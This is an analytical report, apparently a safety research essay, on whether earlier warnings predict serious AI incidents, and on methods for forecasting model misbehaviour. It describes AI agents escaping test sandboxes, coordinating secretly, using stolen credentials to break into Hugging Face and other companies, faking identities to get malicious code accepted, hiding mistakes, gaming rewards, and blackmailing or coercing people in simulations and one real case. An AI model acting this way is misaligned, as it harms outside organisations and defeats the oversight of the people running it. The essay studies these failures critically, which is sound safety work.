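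The New York Times, which ran the story, saw the messages, so the complaint doesn't rest on anyone's memory. The story gives no exact date for the messages, and the employees spoke anonymously. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story discloses. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the email exchange.

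OpenAI's report supports the employees on the main point. The company already had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but focused it more on staff's use of coding agents than on research tests. If executives had extended that system in the spring, it might have caught the message board in May. Monitoring was one of the barriers that failed, so the employees' emails had identified a specific weakness rather than just a general problem with culture.

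But the warning was vague as a forecast. According to the newspaper's account, the emails didn't mention the package service, cooperation between agents or attacks on other companies. Employees at any fast-moving developer could probably write a similar email in most months, and most of those months would pass without a break-in. An executive who took the warning seriously would have had good reason to improve monitoring but little reason to expect a disaster in July.

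NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, describes older concerns. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked. OpenAI said it now reviews the tools regularly. The sandbox complaint fits the break-in well, but most of the story's concerns were about foreign spies and rival companies stealing OpenAI's technology. Sources who talk to reporters after a scandal may also remember relevant warnings better than irrelevant ones.

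The September story gives some evidence of a common cause. Outside researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had been slow or defensive about unrelated flaws. One group, from the security company Hacktron, found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. OpenAI's security chief at first called their methods "pretty sad", but he then apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group found a flaw in September that exposed users' chat logs, and OpenAI did not answer its report until a researcher contacted friends at the company.

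Neither flaw could have helped the agents reach Hugging Face. If OpenAI was slow to handle all kinds of findings, the break-in and the neglected reports may both have come from the same habits, much as Silicon Valley Bank's weak password controls and liquidity problems may both have come from growing too fast. But the reporters were looking for complaints, and the story doesn't include a count of the reports OpenAI handled well. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on the outside researchers' findings.

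### How much could staff have known?

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is harder to say whether staff should have acted on them given the information they had at the time.

The June 27 alert is the most difficult to judge. A tool reported that agents were scanning a network during a test of whether agents can hack, and responders may have seen many such alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its tools raised, and this one would have looked the same whether they were common or rare. If only this alert came before a break-in, the positive predictive value was 0.2% if the tools raised 500 similar alerts in a year, and 20% if they raised five.

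However, besides what was in the alert, the responders had found that agents were leaving each other messages and using a shared service to get into the network. Such cases must have been much rarer than network scans, so a record of all scanning alerts would understate how serious this one was. A test of hacking skills gives agents a reason to probe their targets, but no obvious reason to organise with agents in other sandboxes.

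Stopping the test would also have caused fairly little disruption. Suppose a one-day pause loses one day of work, while a break-in loses the equivalent of 100 days. The pause is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the break-in. OpenAI later abandoned the model and moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, so 100 days may not be a large overestimate. The on-call staff might reasonably have decided differently, since they didn't know what would follow and may have faced many requests to pause.

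The missed escalation probably mattered more than the missed pause. A pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to find out what was wrong. OpenAI did pause its cyber tests in early July, and agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. If the on-call staff had stopped the June test and somebody had restarted it a few days later without investigating, the result might have been much the same. If leaders had known that agents had been sharing ways to reach the internet since before July, they would have had a strong reason to ask whether the package service needed any outside connection.

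The logs from May also showed OpenAI's agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face before the July break-in there. On May 13, an agent searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file and used a login token that somebody had left exposed online. On May 26, other agents used more exposed tokens to create a repository there and set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI says that this activity came from an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence of a link to the break-in. It doesn't say whether the team that noticed the message board in May also saw this activity.

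These events also make it unclear when the serious incident began. If any loss of containment counts as a serious incident, the agents' unauthorised internet access on May 26 may already qualify. In that case, the late-May sighting was the discovery of an incident, and the only earlier signs were some files and notes that nobody is known to have noticed, and perhaps the undated emails. If the incident began only when agents broke into Hugging Face in July, staff had at least three warnings. The definition therefore determines whether this case counts as one where the warning signs nearly failed to predict the incident or one where they clearly predicted it and people ignored them. Researchers studying many developers would have to choose a definition before looking at the outcomes.

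The agents' excursions between late May and July 10 apparently caused no serious harm to outsiders. Anyone who knew about them could have found this reassuring, as NASA's managers did with the foam. But OpenAI was about to run a more persistent model in very large numbers.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI revised and expanded the system after the incident, and it says that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour when it went back through old records. The system should therefore do well on this case. A fairer test would use an attack its designers had never seen and also count how often the system pages staff about harmless tests, but OpenAI's report includes neither result.

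Even if the claim is correct, the page might have come late. Agents first reached the internet on July 8 and first extracted private data from Hugging Face early on July 11, more than three days later. A page just over a day before the breach would have come about two days after the agents got out. Staff could still have had enough time to stop them if they had acted on the page. The June alert also reached staff in time, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that paged staff should pause the activity unless they can quickly confirm that the alarm is false.

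### Who has checked OpenAI's account?

Wijk and colleagues confirmed much of what happened between the agents, but they could not confirm who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The three investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims. The account of the internal team in May, the on-call decision in June and the uninformed leaders in July therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

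They did find support for one of OpenAI's claims, that the agents' bulletin board existed before the June 27 alert. At their request, OpenAI shared the log of the agent it believed had first gained administrator rights on June 26. In its reasoning, that agent described finding a bulletin board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

The evidence for July is much stronger. The investigators read or searched about 1,300 agent logs and a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their logs were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many of the logs had gaps, so the logs recorded only a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the investigators'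 report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models for free.

The investigators' main difficulty was the amount of text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search the logs. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They had no specific evidence that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their counts of agents and messages are probably close, but their explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

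Senators have asked about the period that the investigators could not cover. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on September 9 and called its decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour "reckless". He complained that the company had redacted important details and asked for its policies and records by October 1. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties had sent OpenAI questions.

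OpenAI also faces lawsuits. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes one based on the claim that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. By late November, California's attorney general had also sued, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without adequate supervision or safety procedures and then hid information from the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it.

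Altman defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages, arguing that some risks appear only once a system is used outside the company. That argument has limited bearing here because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The allegations remain unproven. If the California case goes far enough for the state to obtain OpenAI's internal records, those records could show what the May team reported, why the on-call staff let the June test continue, and how many similar alerts staff had already dismissed without harm.

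## Other cases at AI developers, including warnings that were acted on

To find out how often warnings like those at OpenAI come before an incident, a researcher also needs cases in which a developer fixed the fault, or did not fix it and no incident followed.

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) collected 18 incidents in which AI agents broke a rule or exceeded their limits, using developers' disclosures, government reports, independent investigations and victims' accounts. They each classified every incident before comparing notes. They acknowledge that an incident could enter their list only if somebody had noticed it and made it public, so the list omits warnings that were not followed by an incident. Developers have described a few such warnings in their publications about how they train their models.

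### One testing company, several developers

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking tests. The tests, built by an outside firm called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in the instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

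Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the company was real.

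Google's Gemini had done much the same in May. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, it guessed a password at one company and used exposed login details at two others. Irregular had also run that test, in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real company and the test system was again connected to the internet by mistake. Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

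Less is known about Meta's case. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links it to Irregular's tests too, and reports Meta's position that its model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack. That article and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* both list OpenAI among Irregular's affected clients. But Irregular's mistake can't explain the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents got out through a package service that OpenAI itself ran.

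No published account describes anyone finding the misconfiguration before July, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular had known about it. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so other developers apparently learned of the fault within days of its discovery.

The evidence had been available since the earliest of the three incidents in April, a month before Google's tests. If Anthropic or Irregular had read those transcripts at the time, they could have warned Google before Gemini broke into anything. Reading them would not have taken long, since Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and it started this larger review because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

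Recording Anthropic, Google and Meta as three developers that had incidents without warning would count one supplier's mistake three times. The shared supplier also limits what each developer's own findings could have predicted. Even a complete record of the faults in Google's systems would not have included a network setting at Irregular unless someone at Google had checked it.

### What a second search found

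Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. They included a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Irregular had built this test too, so the exposure had begun at least six months before anyone noticed.

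Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. On September 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but the people who designed the search already knew about all four incidents. A stricter test would be to hide some invented break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

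The two searches also give very different base rates. The first review found six runs that involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The wider search found seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because its total includes so much ordinary activity. A board deciding whether to allow more hacking tests should use a figure much closer to the first rate.

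Somebody may still have seen a warning sign. In a letter dated September 2, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. He also repeated an unanswered question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before July 23. Anthropic's statement that nobody knew of the misconfiguration doesn't settle this, because someone could have noticed strange traffic without knowing the cause.

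Casar had good reason to press the point. OpenAI disclosed its break-in on July 21 but did not reveal until its August 26 report that an internal team had seen agents communicating in late May. Without that report, the Hugging Face case might also have been recorded as an incident with no earlier finding.

### Faults that Anthropic had already described

Anthropic first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame. The models had apparently treated everything they attacked as part of a simulation.

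Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its conclusion. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the attack to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had shown *biased reasoning*, meaning that it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and *recklessness*, meaning that it was willing to risk harm to finish a task.

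Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In one test, a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical, then justified it to itself and did it. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials.

Whether these break-ins count as incidents with an earlier finding therefore depends on how they are explained. Nobody is known to have found the open internet connection beforehand, but Anthropic had recorded the model's faults. Someone classifying the cases in August would have attributed them to the connection, and someone doing so in late September to the model's faults.

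These earlier findings would have been a poor basis for a forecast. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, so its system card could not have been available before the January incident. Price-fixing in a simulated business is very different from uploading malware to a public registry, and readers of the system cards had no obvious way to tell that these two faults would matter more than the others listed. Anthropic says its own pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted area.

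By July 24, however, Anthropic had a much more specific warning about Mythos 5. From July 25 to 28, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran hacking tests on the model with internet access deliberately switched on. In 43 runs, agents based on Mythos 5 took 17 actions that the institute had not authorized, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused it, so the episode was a near miss.

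According to its July report, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27. The report doesn't mention the institute, so it is unclear whether the testers knew what Mythos 5 had done. Someone who did know could reasonably have predicted trouble. This is one of the few warnings at AI developers that clearly pointed to a particular model in a particular kind of test, and it had only just come to light.

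### Warnings that led to repairs

Anthropic has described several faults that it found during training and tried to fix. They concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives automatic scores that reward success. Each task and its scoring system is called an environment. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the work.

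In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without these habits, and changed the training environments. The company has reported no incident of this kind since.

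Anthropic made a larger repair in April. It was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding models for the content of their private reasoning, which risks teaching models to hide their thinking. The company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and reward hacking, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

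The repair was incomplete because human reviewers had, in some cases, dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In August, Anthropic suspected that leftover flaws of this kind had contributed to the break-ins, but its September review found limited support for that. The researchers found biased reasoning in training runs, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. They could not identify a single root cause.

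Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort in early April and redirected about 150 product engineers to it. They cut the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and tightened security in the environments where models run. By the company's own account, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic had recognised a general danger and put substantial resources into addressing it, but the effort didn't cover the evaluations through which its models had been breaking into outside companies.

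OpenAI has also disclosed a problem that it acted on. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote summaries of its own work that instructed its later self to conceal mistakes. One summary proposed inventing historical data and disclosing this only if asked. A monitor that covered 20% of training samples caught the behaviour six weeks later. Lemieux and Abouzeid record that OpenAI then changed how it graded answers, because it suspected that deceptive answers had been earning higher rewards. Nobody has publicly linked this behaviour to an incident. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no account of that attack traces it to concealed mistakes.

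### OpenAI's second escape, and David Robinson's criticism

OpenAI removed the package service after the Hugging Face break-in, but in late September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

Whether this is a repeat finding depends on how the first one was worded. If OpenAI's staff had recorded a flaw in the package service, September's escape was probably a new problem. If they had recorded that agents could escape containment, the same finding had come back within about two months, after a much larger repair than the one in early July. The broader wording is more useful to a board because it keeps the item open until OpenAI can show that containment works. But the item could stay open forever, since no developer can prove that its agents have no way out.

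David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model launches, resigned soon afterwards. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment", looking for problems and strengthening its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and his view that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wants developers to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wants new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

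In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, adding that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also says it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI did slow down with the September pause, but the pause came after an escape, so it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that the company waits for failures.

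If Robinson is right, unremedied findings will be a weak predictor of serious incidents, because developers will often learn of a fault only when it causes one. The misconfigured tests fit this pattern, but the Hugging Face case fits it less well because several groups of OpenAI staff had already seen the agents misbehaving.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation also needs care, because those industries learn from failures too. The NRC's precursor programme depends on equipment that has already broken, and nobody foresaw the corrosion at Davis-Besse. But when one barrier fails at a reactor, several more remain, so its operators can often learn from a broken pump rather than a meltdown. Robinson himself makes this argument in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, which quotes him saying that developers work with "far less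 redundancy and rigor". Anthropic made a similar point about the July incidents when it admitted that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment.

### Blackmail in simulations

Some alarming findings have had no matching incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who placed 16 AI models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them. The models sometimes used blackmail or leaked information. None of the 18 incidents on Lemieux and Abouzeid's list involves a model in real use blackmailing someone to avoid replacement.

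One incident comes fairly close. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. In its follow-up research on such behaviour, Anthropic called the episode a real-world warning sign. But Lemieux and Abouzeid have little confidence that the agent acted on its own, because its anonymous operator later came forward.

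The prediction that models will blackmail employees who plan to replace them has not come true so far. If the finding was more broadly that models will try to coerce people who get in their way, the matplotlib attack and the fake identities in the British tests may count as examples.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by whether anyone had removed the cause of the finding before the outcome.

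| | Incident followed | No matching incident known |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier finding documented | Break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models, if the cause was the test setup | Not recorded by anyone |
| Finding open or only partly fixed | OpenAI's alerts before Hugging Face; OpenAI's weak containment before the September escape; Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness before the break-ins; Mythos 5's conduct before the British tests (a near miss) | Blackmail in simulated companies |
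| Finding apparently fixed | None | Mythos Preview's reward hacking; GPT-5.6 Sol's concealed mistakes |

The table is weaker evidence than it appears that unfixed findings lead to incidents and fixed ones don't, because the empty cell in the bottom row is almost guaranteed. If the February habits had reappeared and caused harm, Anthropic would have concluded that the repair had failed, and the case would have moved up a row. The bottom row can contain an incident only if somebody tests each repair and records the result before the outcome is known.

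The two cases in that row with no later incident can't count as correct forecasts or as false alarms, because the problems were repaired before anyone could see whether they would cause an incident. Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer, for example, might have become dangerous or might have remained an annoying habit.

A longer list of successful repairs would add little evidence that repairs prevent incidents. Suppose a developer fixes 20 findings and has no related incident. If each finding had a 5% chance of causing an incident when left alone, there would have been about a 36% chance of no incidents without any repairs (0.95^20). With a 1% chance each, it would have been about 82%. The absence of incidents would therefore be unsurprising even if the repairs had done nothing.

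Anthropic partly got around this problem by leaving some findings unfixed on purpose. It trained a separate model on 80 real training environments where monitoring had caught reward hacking or reviewers had found that it was possible, then tested the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

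This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that unremedied findings at an AI developer can cause dangerous behaviour, because the comparison with the earlier version of the model rules out many other explanations. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, where flawed environments are mixed with many sound ones, and all the harm in the experiment was simulated. The flawed environments were tested as a group, so the results can't show whether any particular one of the 80 findings mattered and give engineers little help in deciding which to fix first.

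Every cell of the table depends on what developers disclose. Google decided not to announce Gemini's break-ins because they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* says OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until journalists reported it. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, and that OpenAI revealed this months later. Until then, OpenAI's record for the weeks before the Hugging Face incident looked better than it was.

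Earlier findings are more likely to become public after an incident, when investigators search old logs and members of Congress ask who knew. Companies also have a reason to describe problems they fixed, as Anthropic did a month after admitting to the break-ins, but little reason to publish a fault they left unfixed if it has harmed nobody.

Suppose that developers have 1,000 open findings and 1,000 that they have marked as fixed, and that the public learns about 80% of the findings that lead to an incident but only 2% of the rest.

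| | Followed by an incident | True share | Share among published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 40 of 59, or 68% |
| Marked as fixed | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 8 of 28, or 29% |

A reader of the published cases would think that most open findings end in an incident. The reader would also underestimate the value of fixing findings, because open ones would look about 2.4 times as dangerous as those marked fixed, when they are five times as dangerous. If companies instead published 10% of the fixed findings that led to no incident, to show how careful they were, open findings would look about nine times as dangerous.

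Most of the quiet cases may be unknown even to the developers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's own figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters choose those 50, so they should include a disproportionate share of serious cases. No person decides whether the other 99,950 or so are harmless, so no researcher could place them in either category.

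## Whether test results forecast how AI models behave in use

Serious incidents are rare and the public record is incomplete, so nobody can yet work out how often a developer's findings come before one. Smaller faults are common enough to count. For example, a developer can measure how often a model lies about its work in a test, then count how often it lies to customers after release. Such comparisons can establish whether a fault found in testing turns up later and whether it is about as common as the test implied, but not that a finding leads to a serious incident.

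### From a small test to a large deployment

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. In a million conversations, the expected number of failures is:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a million conversations without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures. Testers who saw no failures in 1,000 conversations could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

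*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt might produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. The researchers therefore estimated each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad output on any one try. A jailbreak that failed in the test but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working is a little like a nuclear precursor, because nothing went wrong but the tester can estimate how likely it was to succeed.

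Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will go when people send many more prompts. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If ψ(n) is the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, then approximately:

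log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to larger values of n.

In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 prompts work at least once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the top 1 in 1,000 work at least once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 at 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the best in a test of 1,000.

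In the main experiments, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to work. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, instead of just the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time.

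The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 1,000. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little computation but is unlike real misuse. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

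Jones and colleagues also tested whether a business's standing instructions to a model could lead it to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. When no instructions in the small test made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, modestly better than the simpler method's 18.

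The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas a billion prompts is a million times as large as a test of 1,000. A developer could use the method to decide which failed jailbreaks to fix before release, but has little basis for treating the result as the true risk from determined attackers.

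### Replaying real conversations

Testers often write prompts to provoke a failure, as in the simulated blackmail experiments, so the failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations built instead from conversations that users had with its released models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the successor, a forecasting method, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations with the previous model, remove the last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers showing each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

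The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table gives some of the forecasts, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
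| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a developer could have acted on it before release. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 21 for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

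OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions made by replaying conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Williams and colleagues also compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

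A much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, was about as accurate overall as the replay method. The replay method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about. But the researchers could identify these cases only after the release, so a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether a given forecast was one of them.

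The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find the source of the errors. The biggest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the difference it most suspected of causing them.

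Even a perfect simulation would have to predict behaviour that changes over time. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between models. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation.

The replay method can't measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. The main study also left out both Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and customers who build the models into their own software. Its good results therefore concern common faults in chat, but most serious incidents at AI developers have involved agents using tools.

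Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original code and records of earlier tool use. They used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's misbehaviour but did not publish the rates that followed, so its accuracy for a new agent is unknown.

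Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, their estimates of misbehaviour rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. An outside auditor could therefore use public data to roughly check a developer's claims about chat, but not its claims about agents.

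### Warning signs during training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the training records of the model behind most of the attack. During one run, the model increasingly probed computer systems outside its tasks. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and earned a reward.

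OpenAI also looked for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every unauthorised message equally would have missed the change.

Both increases came before the break-in and resembled what the agents later did, so they could have been useful warnings. But OpenAI found them only afterwards, in a run it chose because of the attack. If the same increases occur in most training runs, including those that produce harmless models, they would be little use for forecasting. OpenAI could find out by running the same search on its earlier models. It plans to set thresholds for intervening during training, and it would need this comparison to know how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

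*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecaster that tries to predict failures before training starts. Given a model's name, a set of training examples and a type of failure, it estimates the chance that training on those examples will make the failure significantly more common. On a benchmark of 17 models, 32 sets of examples and 16 types of failure, the forecaster did well above chance without running the model. This work concerns *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers. The Hugging Face model picked up some of its habits through reinforcement learning, where the training examples don't contain the bad behaviour in advance, so forecasting may be harder.

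### Safeguards switched off during testing

OpenAI also built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that led to the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. The company's report calls this setup Codex in one place and ChatGPT in another.

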